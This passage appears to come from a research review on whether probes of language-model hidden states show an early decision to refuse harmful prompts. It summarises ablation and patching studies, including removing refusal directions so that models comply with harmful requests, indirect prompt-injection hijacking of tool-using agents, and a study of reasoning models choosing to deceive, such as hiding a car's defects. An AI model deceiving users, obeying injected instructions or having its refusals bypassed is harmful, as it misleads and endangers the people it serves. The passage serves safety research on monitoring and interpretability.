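An instruction pattern could produce an even earlier onset. Suppose most harmful training prompts begin with "How can I" and most benign ones with "Write" or "List". A probe could then separate them at the first word, before the user mentions a subject. Wang and colleagues' first-layer results suggest that such shortcuts take very little computation.

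The way researchers train probes to run on every token can give trigger words more influence. He and colleagues point out that earlier probes of this kind give most weight to a few high-scoring tokens. These probes kept raising false alarms on specialist vocabulary even though their training data included many harmless texts from the same fields.

Before the end of the user's text, wording is probably a more serious alternative explanation for the probe's results than the model's plan to refuse. Mishra and colleagues found only a weak link with the model's decision at the instruction token, and there is no obvious reason for that link to be stronger earlier in the prompt. The exception is a prompt that has been cut short and had the closing template tokens added back.

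The disagreement statistic, Π, could settle the question. A researcher could run several models on the same prompts, train a probe for each model at every word, and compute Π along the prompt. The comparison would have to be by word because different models split text into different tokens. If Π stayed near zero and the probes were about as accurate as a strong text classifier, wording would be the likely explanation. To show a judgment beyond the text, the probes would have to beat that classifier and not flag the harmless twin.

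### The case for probes

A probe that responds only to wording can still be useful if it takes very little compute. Kramár and colleagues note that a probe removes the need to run another language model over the text. The probe that He and colleagues built for Llama-3.1-8B has 262,000 parameters, while fine-tuning a copy of the model as a classifier adds about 90 million and requires running that copy. On a version of AUROC that emphasizes low false-alarm rates, the probe and the fine-tuned classifier scored about the same on biology (82.2% and 82.4%). The probe was better on chemistry (76.3% against 66.4%) and worse on general high-stakes conversations (66.5% against 74.0%).

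A probe uses much less compute than a second language model, but has little advantage in compute over simple text classifiers. A word-count classifier uses as little as a probe, and one built on sentence embeddings needs only a small extra network. A probe therefore has to be more accurate than these classifiers to justify access to the model's internals.

Defenders of probes can also question the comparison with refusals, because a company would use both. The models refused only 4.7% of harmful prompts with persuasive framing, while some probes at the instruction token caught up to 26%, so a probe could help where refusals are weakest. However, it would add false alarms, and the models refused 65% of harmful prompts with slang or misspellings, more than most of these probes caught.

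More labeled data helps in some cases, but the kind of data seems to matter more than the amount. Schwarz fitted directions to a broader collection of about 3,000 requests from 43 harmful and harmless categories, using a method that gives less weight to directions along which requests generally vary a lot. On the 70 matched pairs, which were not used for training, these directions had AUROCs of 0.943 to 0.974, compared with at most 0.860 for the directions from AdvBench and Alpaca. With thresholds also set on the broader collection, they caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and flagged 13% to 26% of their harmless counterparts.

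This suggests that a narrow training set and a crude method caused much of the earlier failure. It doesn't show that the hidden states reveal more than the text does. Testing that would require a comparison with a strong text classifier trained on the same collection. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* reports that training a monitor on veiled versions of harmful requests also makes it depend less on explicit wording, but somewhat worsens its performance on harmless text.

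Probes may also work better on other internal states. Most of the probes in these tests read the hidden state after a whole layer, but He et al. got better results from the vectors that attention or the MLP adds to that state. On their chemistry tests, reading the MLP's additions raised the score by 7 to 12 percentage points.

The model may judge harm better than these probes can reveal. Wang and colleagues asked three of their models directly whether prompts were safe, and the models were right 96% to 100% of the time on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The models needed no training on those datasets and did well on the prompts the probes failed on. A harder test would be to ask the same question about the cleaned prompts and their harmful originals. A model may also work out the answer only when asked, in which case its internal states on the original prompt would contain no judgment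 for a probe to read.

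## Whether the model uses the signal a probe can read

A probe that detects harm early in a prompt can seem to show that the model has already decided to refuse. The argument has four steps:

1. A probe can decode harm from the hidden state at token t.
2. So the model represents the request as harmful at t.
3. So the model uses that representation when it produces its reply.
4. So the model has decided by t whether to refuse.

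Suppose a user writes "I want to make her pay, so find the home address of the nurse who treated my father", and a probe flags the prompt at "pay", the sixth word. At that point the user hasn't asked for anything and might go on to write "so find me a good lawyer". The model could represent the hostility at "pay", use it in its reply, and still help the user find a lawyer. Researchers therefore need separate evidence that the model represents the hostility, that it uses it in its reply, and that it refuses because of it.

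| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Harm is decodable at t | A probe at t works on prompts left out of its training |
| The model represents harm at t | The probe also beats a strong text baseline and doesn't flag harmless twins |
| The model uses the signal | Changing the signal at t changes the reply, and similar changes elsewhere don't |
| The model has decided by t | The outcome stays the same whatever the user plausibly writes next |

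A better probe can't supply evidence of use or of a decision, because it only reads the hidden states and never changes them.

### Decodable and represented

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, a model's vectors for a sentence contain as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. By the same reasoning, a powerful enough probe could detect harmful intent in the vectors even if the model had done little more than store the words.

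*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criteria for representation, one of which is that the system uses the information to perform its task. By that standard, a probe alone cannot show that a model represents harm.

### Ablation, steering and patching

To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers change the signal and let the rest of the model run. They have three common methods:

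- Ablation removes the signal. If r is a harm direction of length 1, the new state is h − (r · h)r. With h = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), that is (0, 4). If the model stops refusing, the refusal depended on something along r.
- Steering adds a multiple of r, as Zhao and colleagues did in their reply inversion test. If the model starts refusing harmless requests, a change along r is enough to cause refusals.
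- Patching copies a hidden state, or part of one, from a run on a different prompt. If the outcome changes to that of the other prompt, the copied part was enough to change it.

A convincing test also needs controls. A random change of the same size should have little effect, and the model should still write sensible text.

*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) uses patching to test individual tokens in a pair of questions, "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?", in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. It patches one token position across three consecutive layers at a time, then measures how likely the model is to begin its reply with "I'm sorry". Some patches made the model begin with "I'm happy" instead, so a high probability of "I'm" doesn't guarantee a refusal.

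Causal attention prevents later words from affecting the states for "How to make a", so copying those states changes nothing. The earliest word where a patch could cause a refusal is "bomb", which is also the disclosure point.

### Harmful answers despite a harm signal

In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris tested whether a readable harm signal leads to a refusal in models that save computation by skipping some layers for some tokens. On harmful WildJailbreak prompts, the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers 8.3% of the time, while a layer-skipping version called FlexiDepth did so 41.7% of the time.

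Running the skipped layers only during prefill reduced FlexiDepth's rate of harmful answers to 9.6%, while running them only during the reply left it at 36.4%. Much of the computation that prevents harmful answers therefore happens before the reply begins. But running the skipped layers during prefill also raised refusals of safe XSTest questions from 12.0% to 27.6%.

Li and Harris's probes, which read the final input token, reached an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 16. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the probe at layer 20 put the prompt on the harmful side (a positive "danger margin"), but the model still gave a harmful answer.

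Li and Harris don't report how many benign prompts also had a positive margin at layer 20. If the probe put most benign prompts on the harmful side too, the 62 cases would be weak evidence of recognition. The AUROC of 0.946 makes that less likely, but it measures ranking at layer 16, not classification at the layer 20 threshold.

They also changed whether the model ran a single later layer while it processed the prompt. In two cases, the model refused the request when it ran a layer and complied when it skipped that layer. One prompt asked for a fake news report, and the other asked for an exposé based on unverified claims. The layer-16 probe strongly classified both prompts as harmful.

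Skipping or restoring a later layer rarely changed whether the model refused. In cases where two automatic judges agreed, skipping a layer turned six refusals into harmful answers, and restoring a skipped layer turned one harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals didn't change. The reversals show that the state at layer 16 didn't determine the outcome in those cases. They don't show that the later layer normally uses the harm signal, because skipping a layer also removes everything else it does.

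In another test, Li and Harris gave the model a request to teach developers how to repair login flaws, but replaced its layer-16 state at the final input token with the state from a request to teach attackers how to exploit them. The model first said it couldn't provide tutorials, then outlined the repairs. A random replacement of the same size didn't produce this opening. This is only one example, but it suggests the state can push the model toward refusal without determining the reply.

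All of these readings come from the end of the prompt, so they don't show whether the model uses a harm signal from an early word.

### When changing a readable signal affects behavior

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, compared the layers where a signal is readable with those where changing it affects behavior. They studied indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent processes, such as an email. Their probe had to detect whether a text was an instruction to follow or data to process, which they call its role.

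In one study, researchers placed the same command after phrases such as "Execute this request" or "Summarize this note", with and without quotation marks. In the hardest test, which reversed the link between the command's role and quotation marks, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.508 for a classifier that used only features such as length and punctuation. But that classifier did not use the words in the prompt, and one that did might do well just by recognizing "execute" and "summarize".

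To test behavior, they used 100 pairs of requests, one for the weather and one for a calculation. At the last token before the model named a tool, they replaced the state h from the calculation request with the state from the weather request. They also tried replacing only the part along the role direction r:

h′ = h + r[r · (h_weather − h)]

| Layer patched | Tool changed, whole state | Tool changed, role direction only | Tool changed, all but the role direction |
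|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 12 or 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that a probe can read role at earlier layers than the ones where changing it strongly affects the choice of tool. But replacing the whole state at layers 8 to 16 had no effect on the choice either, so the delay isn't specific to role. Later layers could probably still get the details of the request from earlier tokens through attention.

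Both requests in each pair are instructions, so they have the same role. If swapping the part along the role direction changes which tool the model uses, that direction must also contain information about tool choice. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures sensitivity to a direction, not the effect of role alone.

Another of their experiments compared positions in the text, which is more relevant to early signals. It used 96 runs from AgentDojo, a test of attacks on agents that use tools. At layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, they reduced the part of the state along a direction that separates hijacked runs from runs that resisted the attack.

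| Position edited | Probe AUROC | Attacks that succeeded | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.4% | – |
| Last token before the action | 0.972 | 31.3% | −53.1 (−63.5 to −42.7) |
| Injected text | 0.842 | 28.1% | −56.3 (−65.6 to −45.8) |
| Random token | 0.504 | 83.3% | −1.0 (−3.1 to 0.0) |

The probe worked best just before the action, but editing the injected text, which comes earlier, was about as effective as editing at that point. So the position where a probe works best isn't necessarily the only or best place to change the outcome.

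The choice of direction mattered too. In a separate set of 240 realistic attacks, editing along the role direction, which had changed the choice of tool in simple requests, left the success rate near its baseline of 34.6%. Editing along a direction trained on the outcomes of similar attacks lowered it to 21.2%.

### Which parts of a probe affect the answer

A probe can combine information that affects the model's answer with information that doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) separated these two kinds of information in a probe for true and false statements. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging factual statements. The probe distinguished true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 at the final prompt token in layer 20.

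They used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network on which NExT-Guard is based, to split the hidden state into 16,384 features. If feature i has direction dᵢ and activation fᵢ, the score from a probe with weights w is approximately

w · h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w · dᵢ)

They ranked the features by their alignment with the probe, |w · dᵢ|, and again by how much a small change in each feature would shift the model's answer toward "True" or "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. They then removed groups of 16 features, or the whole probe direction, and counted how many answers switched.

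| What they removed | Answers that switched | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% | – |
| Features chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features near the top of both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features to which the answer was most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

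The features most aligned with the probe changed its score about three times as much as those near the top of both rankings, but switched half as many answers. One reason is that alignment ignores how active a feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 2 adds 0.6.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, removing the whole probe direction switched more answers than removing any of these groups of features. Despite what the paper's title might suggest, the model seems to use something along that direction, but the probe's weights alone don't identify which features matter.

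It is also unclear whether the important features represent truth. When Tiwari and colleagues removed features near the top of both rankings, 86 of 800 answers switched from "True" to "False" and four switched the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Removing these features may simply have made "False" more likely, just as the refusal direction may have made "No" more likely in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. The main results come from one layer of one model, on a task without harmful requests.

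### Why an intervention can fail

If removing a signal has no effect, the model may still have used it, because the same information could be available elsewhere. For example, Yu and colleagues found that at layer 24, 54.2% of attacks still succeeded after they edited one token, compared with 32.3% when they edited the tool's whole output. Similarly, removing the harm direction at "pay" would leave other information about that word that the model could use at later tokens.

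Other parts of the network can also make up for an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that removing one attention layer could make another compensate. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some of this compensation comes from counterweights, which oppose a signal in proportion to its strength even before any intervention.

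Suppose one component adds 5 to a refusal score, and a second component subtracts 2 in proportion to the first. If a researcher removes the first component, the second's contribution also falls to zero, so the score drops by 3 rather than 5. In four models that judged factual statements, Ahmad and colleagues found this kind of proportional response in 68 of 81 tested directions. Of those 68, 52 opposed the main signal and 16 reinforced it.

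An intervention can also fail because researchers chose a poor direction. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) therefore measures whether an intervention fully changes the target information and whether it leaves other information unchanged, and treats these two goals as a trade-off.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) removed a refusal direction from each of four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models complied with more harmful requests, but their scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30%, so the direction wasn't specific to refusal.

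Some readable signals may still have little effect on refusal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) studied Falcon-Mamba, whose architecture doesn't use attention. It found that harmfulness could be read from a quantity that controls how strongly each token updates the model's memory. The AUROC for this signal was 0.95 on prompts where a probe for surface features scored 0.54, but the paper concludes that the quantity doesn't control refusal.

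### Why a successful intervention can mislead

An intervention can also change the reply by producing a hidden state that no ordinary prompt would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural states lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. If a researcher combines the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin.

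An unnatural internal state can activate parts of the network that don't normally affect the behavior in question. The model might then refuse, as the researcher predicted, for a reason that never applies to real prompts. Grant and colleagues found that three common intervention methods, including patching along a difference of means, produce unnatural states. This isn't always a problem, because later layers may ignore the unnatural part.

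One safeguard is to keep changes to internal states within the range that real prompts produce, as Ahmad and colleagues do when they fit their proportional rule. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) instead moves states along the curved surface where natural states lie.

### Resampling from prefixes

Resampling measures how committed the model is to an outcome without changing any hidden states. A researcher fixes a prefix, samples many continuations from it and records how each one ends. If 10 of 50 continuations from one prefix end in refusal, and 40 of 50 from the next, longer prefix do, the added text has raised the refusal rate from 20% to 80%.

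Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, used this method to study deception in models' own reasoning, not harmful intent in users' prompts. They put four reasoning models in situations where deception would be to their advantage, such as selling a car with hidden defects. They then cut the reasoning off after selected sentences and sampled 50 continuations from each prefix.

They defined a commitment point as a sentence that raises the chance of a deceptive outcome by more than 0.3. With 50 samples at each prefix, that is about three standard errors, so chance would rarely produce such a jump. Depending on the model, 16.0% to 58.2% of deceptive traces contained a commitment point. The first one came, on average, 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning.

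Human readers could often see the change in the text. The majority predicted deception in 26.1% of cases when the passage stopped just before the commitment sentence, and in 78.7% when it included that sentence. The commitment sentence resembles a disclosure point, although here the model wrote the revealing words.

Merrill and Srivastava note that their estimates depend on the threshold and on how they divide the text. Some labels are also crude. In a maze game, any advice that doesn't follow a shortest route counts as deceptive, even if the model just made a mistake.

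*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) instead defines the point of commitment as the earliest prefix after which the model's preferred action no longer changes, and finds an average of six changes before that point. The two definitions can give different results. If the chance of refusal rises slowly from 45% to 55% and stays there, the preferred action changes permanently, but without the jump of 0.3 that the other definition requires.

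### When refusal becomes predictable

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, report something close to a decodability curve for refusal. In four reasoning models, they trained probes to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal, with one probe at each of 20 evenly spaced positions from the start of the user's text to the end of the input. The probes did poorly through most of the prompt and improved sharply near the end. At the first token of the model's reasoning, the AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95.

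This fits with a refusal plan that forms late, but the revealing words in a prompt may also come late. Ri and colleagues had no text baseline along the prompt. They describe using the final layer, where the state in the middle of a prompt may mostly help predict the user's next word. A harm signal could also be readable long before the refusal plan forms.

They then fixed part of the model's reasoning, resampled the final answers, and measured disagreement among them as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. This measure is 1 for an even split and 0.19 when 95% of the answers agree. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the average was below 0.2 in every model, so the outcome rarely changed after that.

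Yamaguchi and colleagues found prompts that the same model refused after some reasoning traces and complied with after others. In one model, the first sentence of the reasoning often settled the outcome, and sentences with almost the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose these prompts because their outcomes varied, so this finding doesn't contradict the average result from Ri and colleagues. But the outcome on such prompts is still open when the reasoning begins, so even a perfect probe at the end of the input could give only a probability of refusal.

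### A probe that fires before the behavior changes

Resampling is harder to apply to prompts, because the user writes them and the model doesn't. One option is to close the chat template after each prefix and sample replies. With 50 replies per prefix, the results for the threatening request might look like this:

| Text so far | Probe score | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| "I want to make her" | 0.30 | 0 of 50 |
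| "… pay" | 0.80 | 3 of 50 |
| "… so find the home" | 0.82 | 6 of 50 |
| "… address" | 0.90 | 33 of 50 |
| "… of the nurse who treated my father" | 0.93 | 47 of 50 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the probe's onset is "pay", the sixth word. The refusal rate is still only 6% there and doesn't jump until "address", five words later, where it rises from 12% to 66%.

The low refusal rate at "pay" doesn't prove that the model ignores the signal, because the user hasn't made a request yet and there is little to refuse. At "home", the sentence is also unfinished, and Kim and colleagues found that this makes a refusal less likely.

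To test whether the model uses the early signal, researchers could remove the harm direction only at "pay" and then run the complete prompt. If this lowered refusals from 94% to 40%, and removing a random direction did not, that would show that the model's reply depends on its state at that word. If refusals stayed at 94%, the model might not use the signal, or it might get the same information elsewhere.

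To test whether the prompt up to "pay" already determines if the model refuses, researchers would change the end of the prompt without intervening on the model's hidden states. If the model refuses 94% of the time when the user asks for the nurse's address but only 2% when the user asks for a lawyer, the refusal was not yet determined at "pay", even if the ablation had shown that the signal affects the reply.
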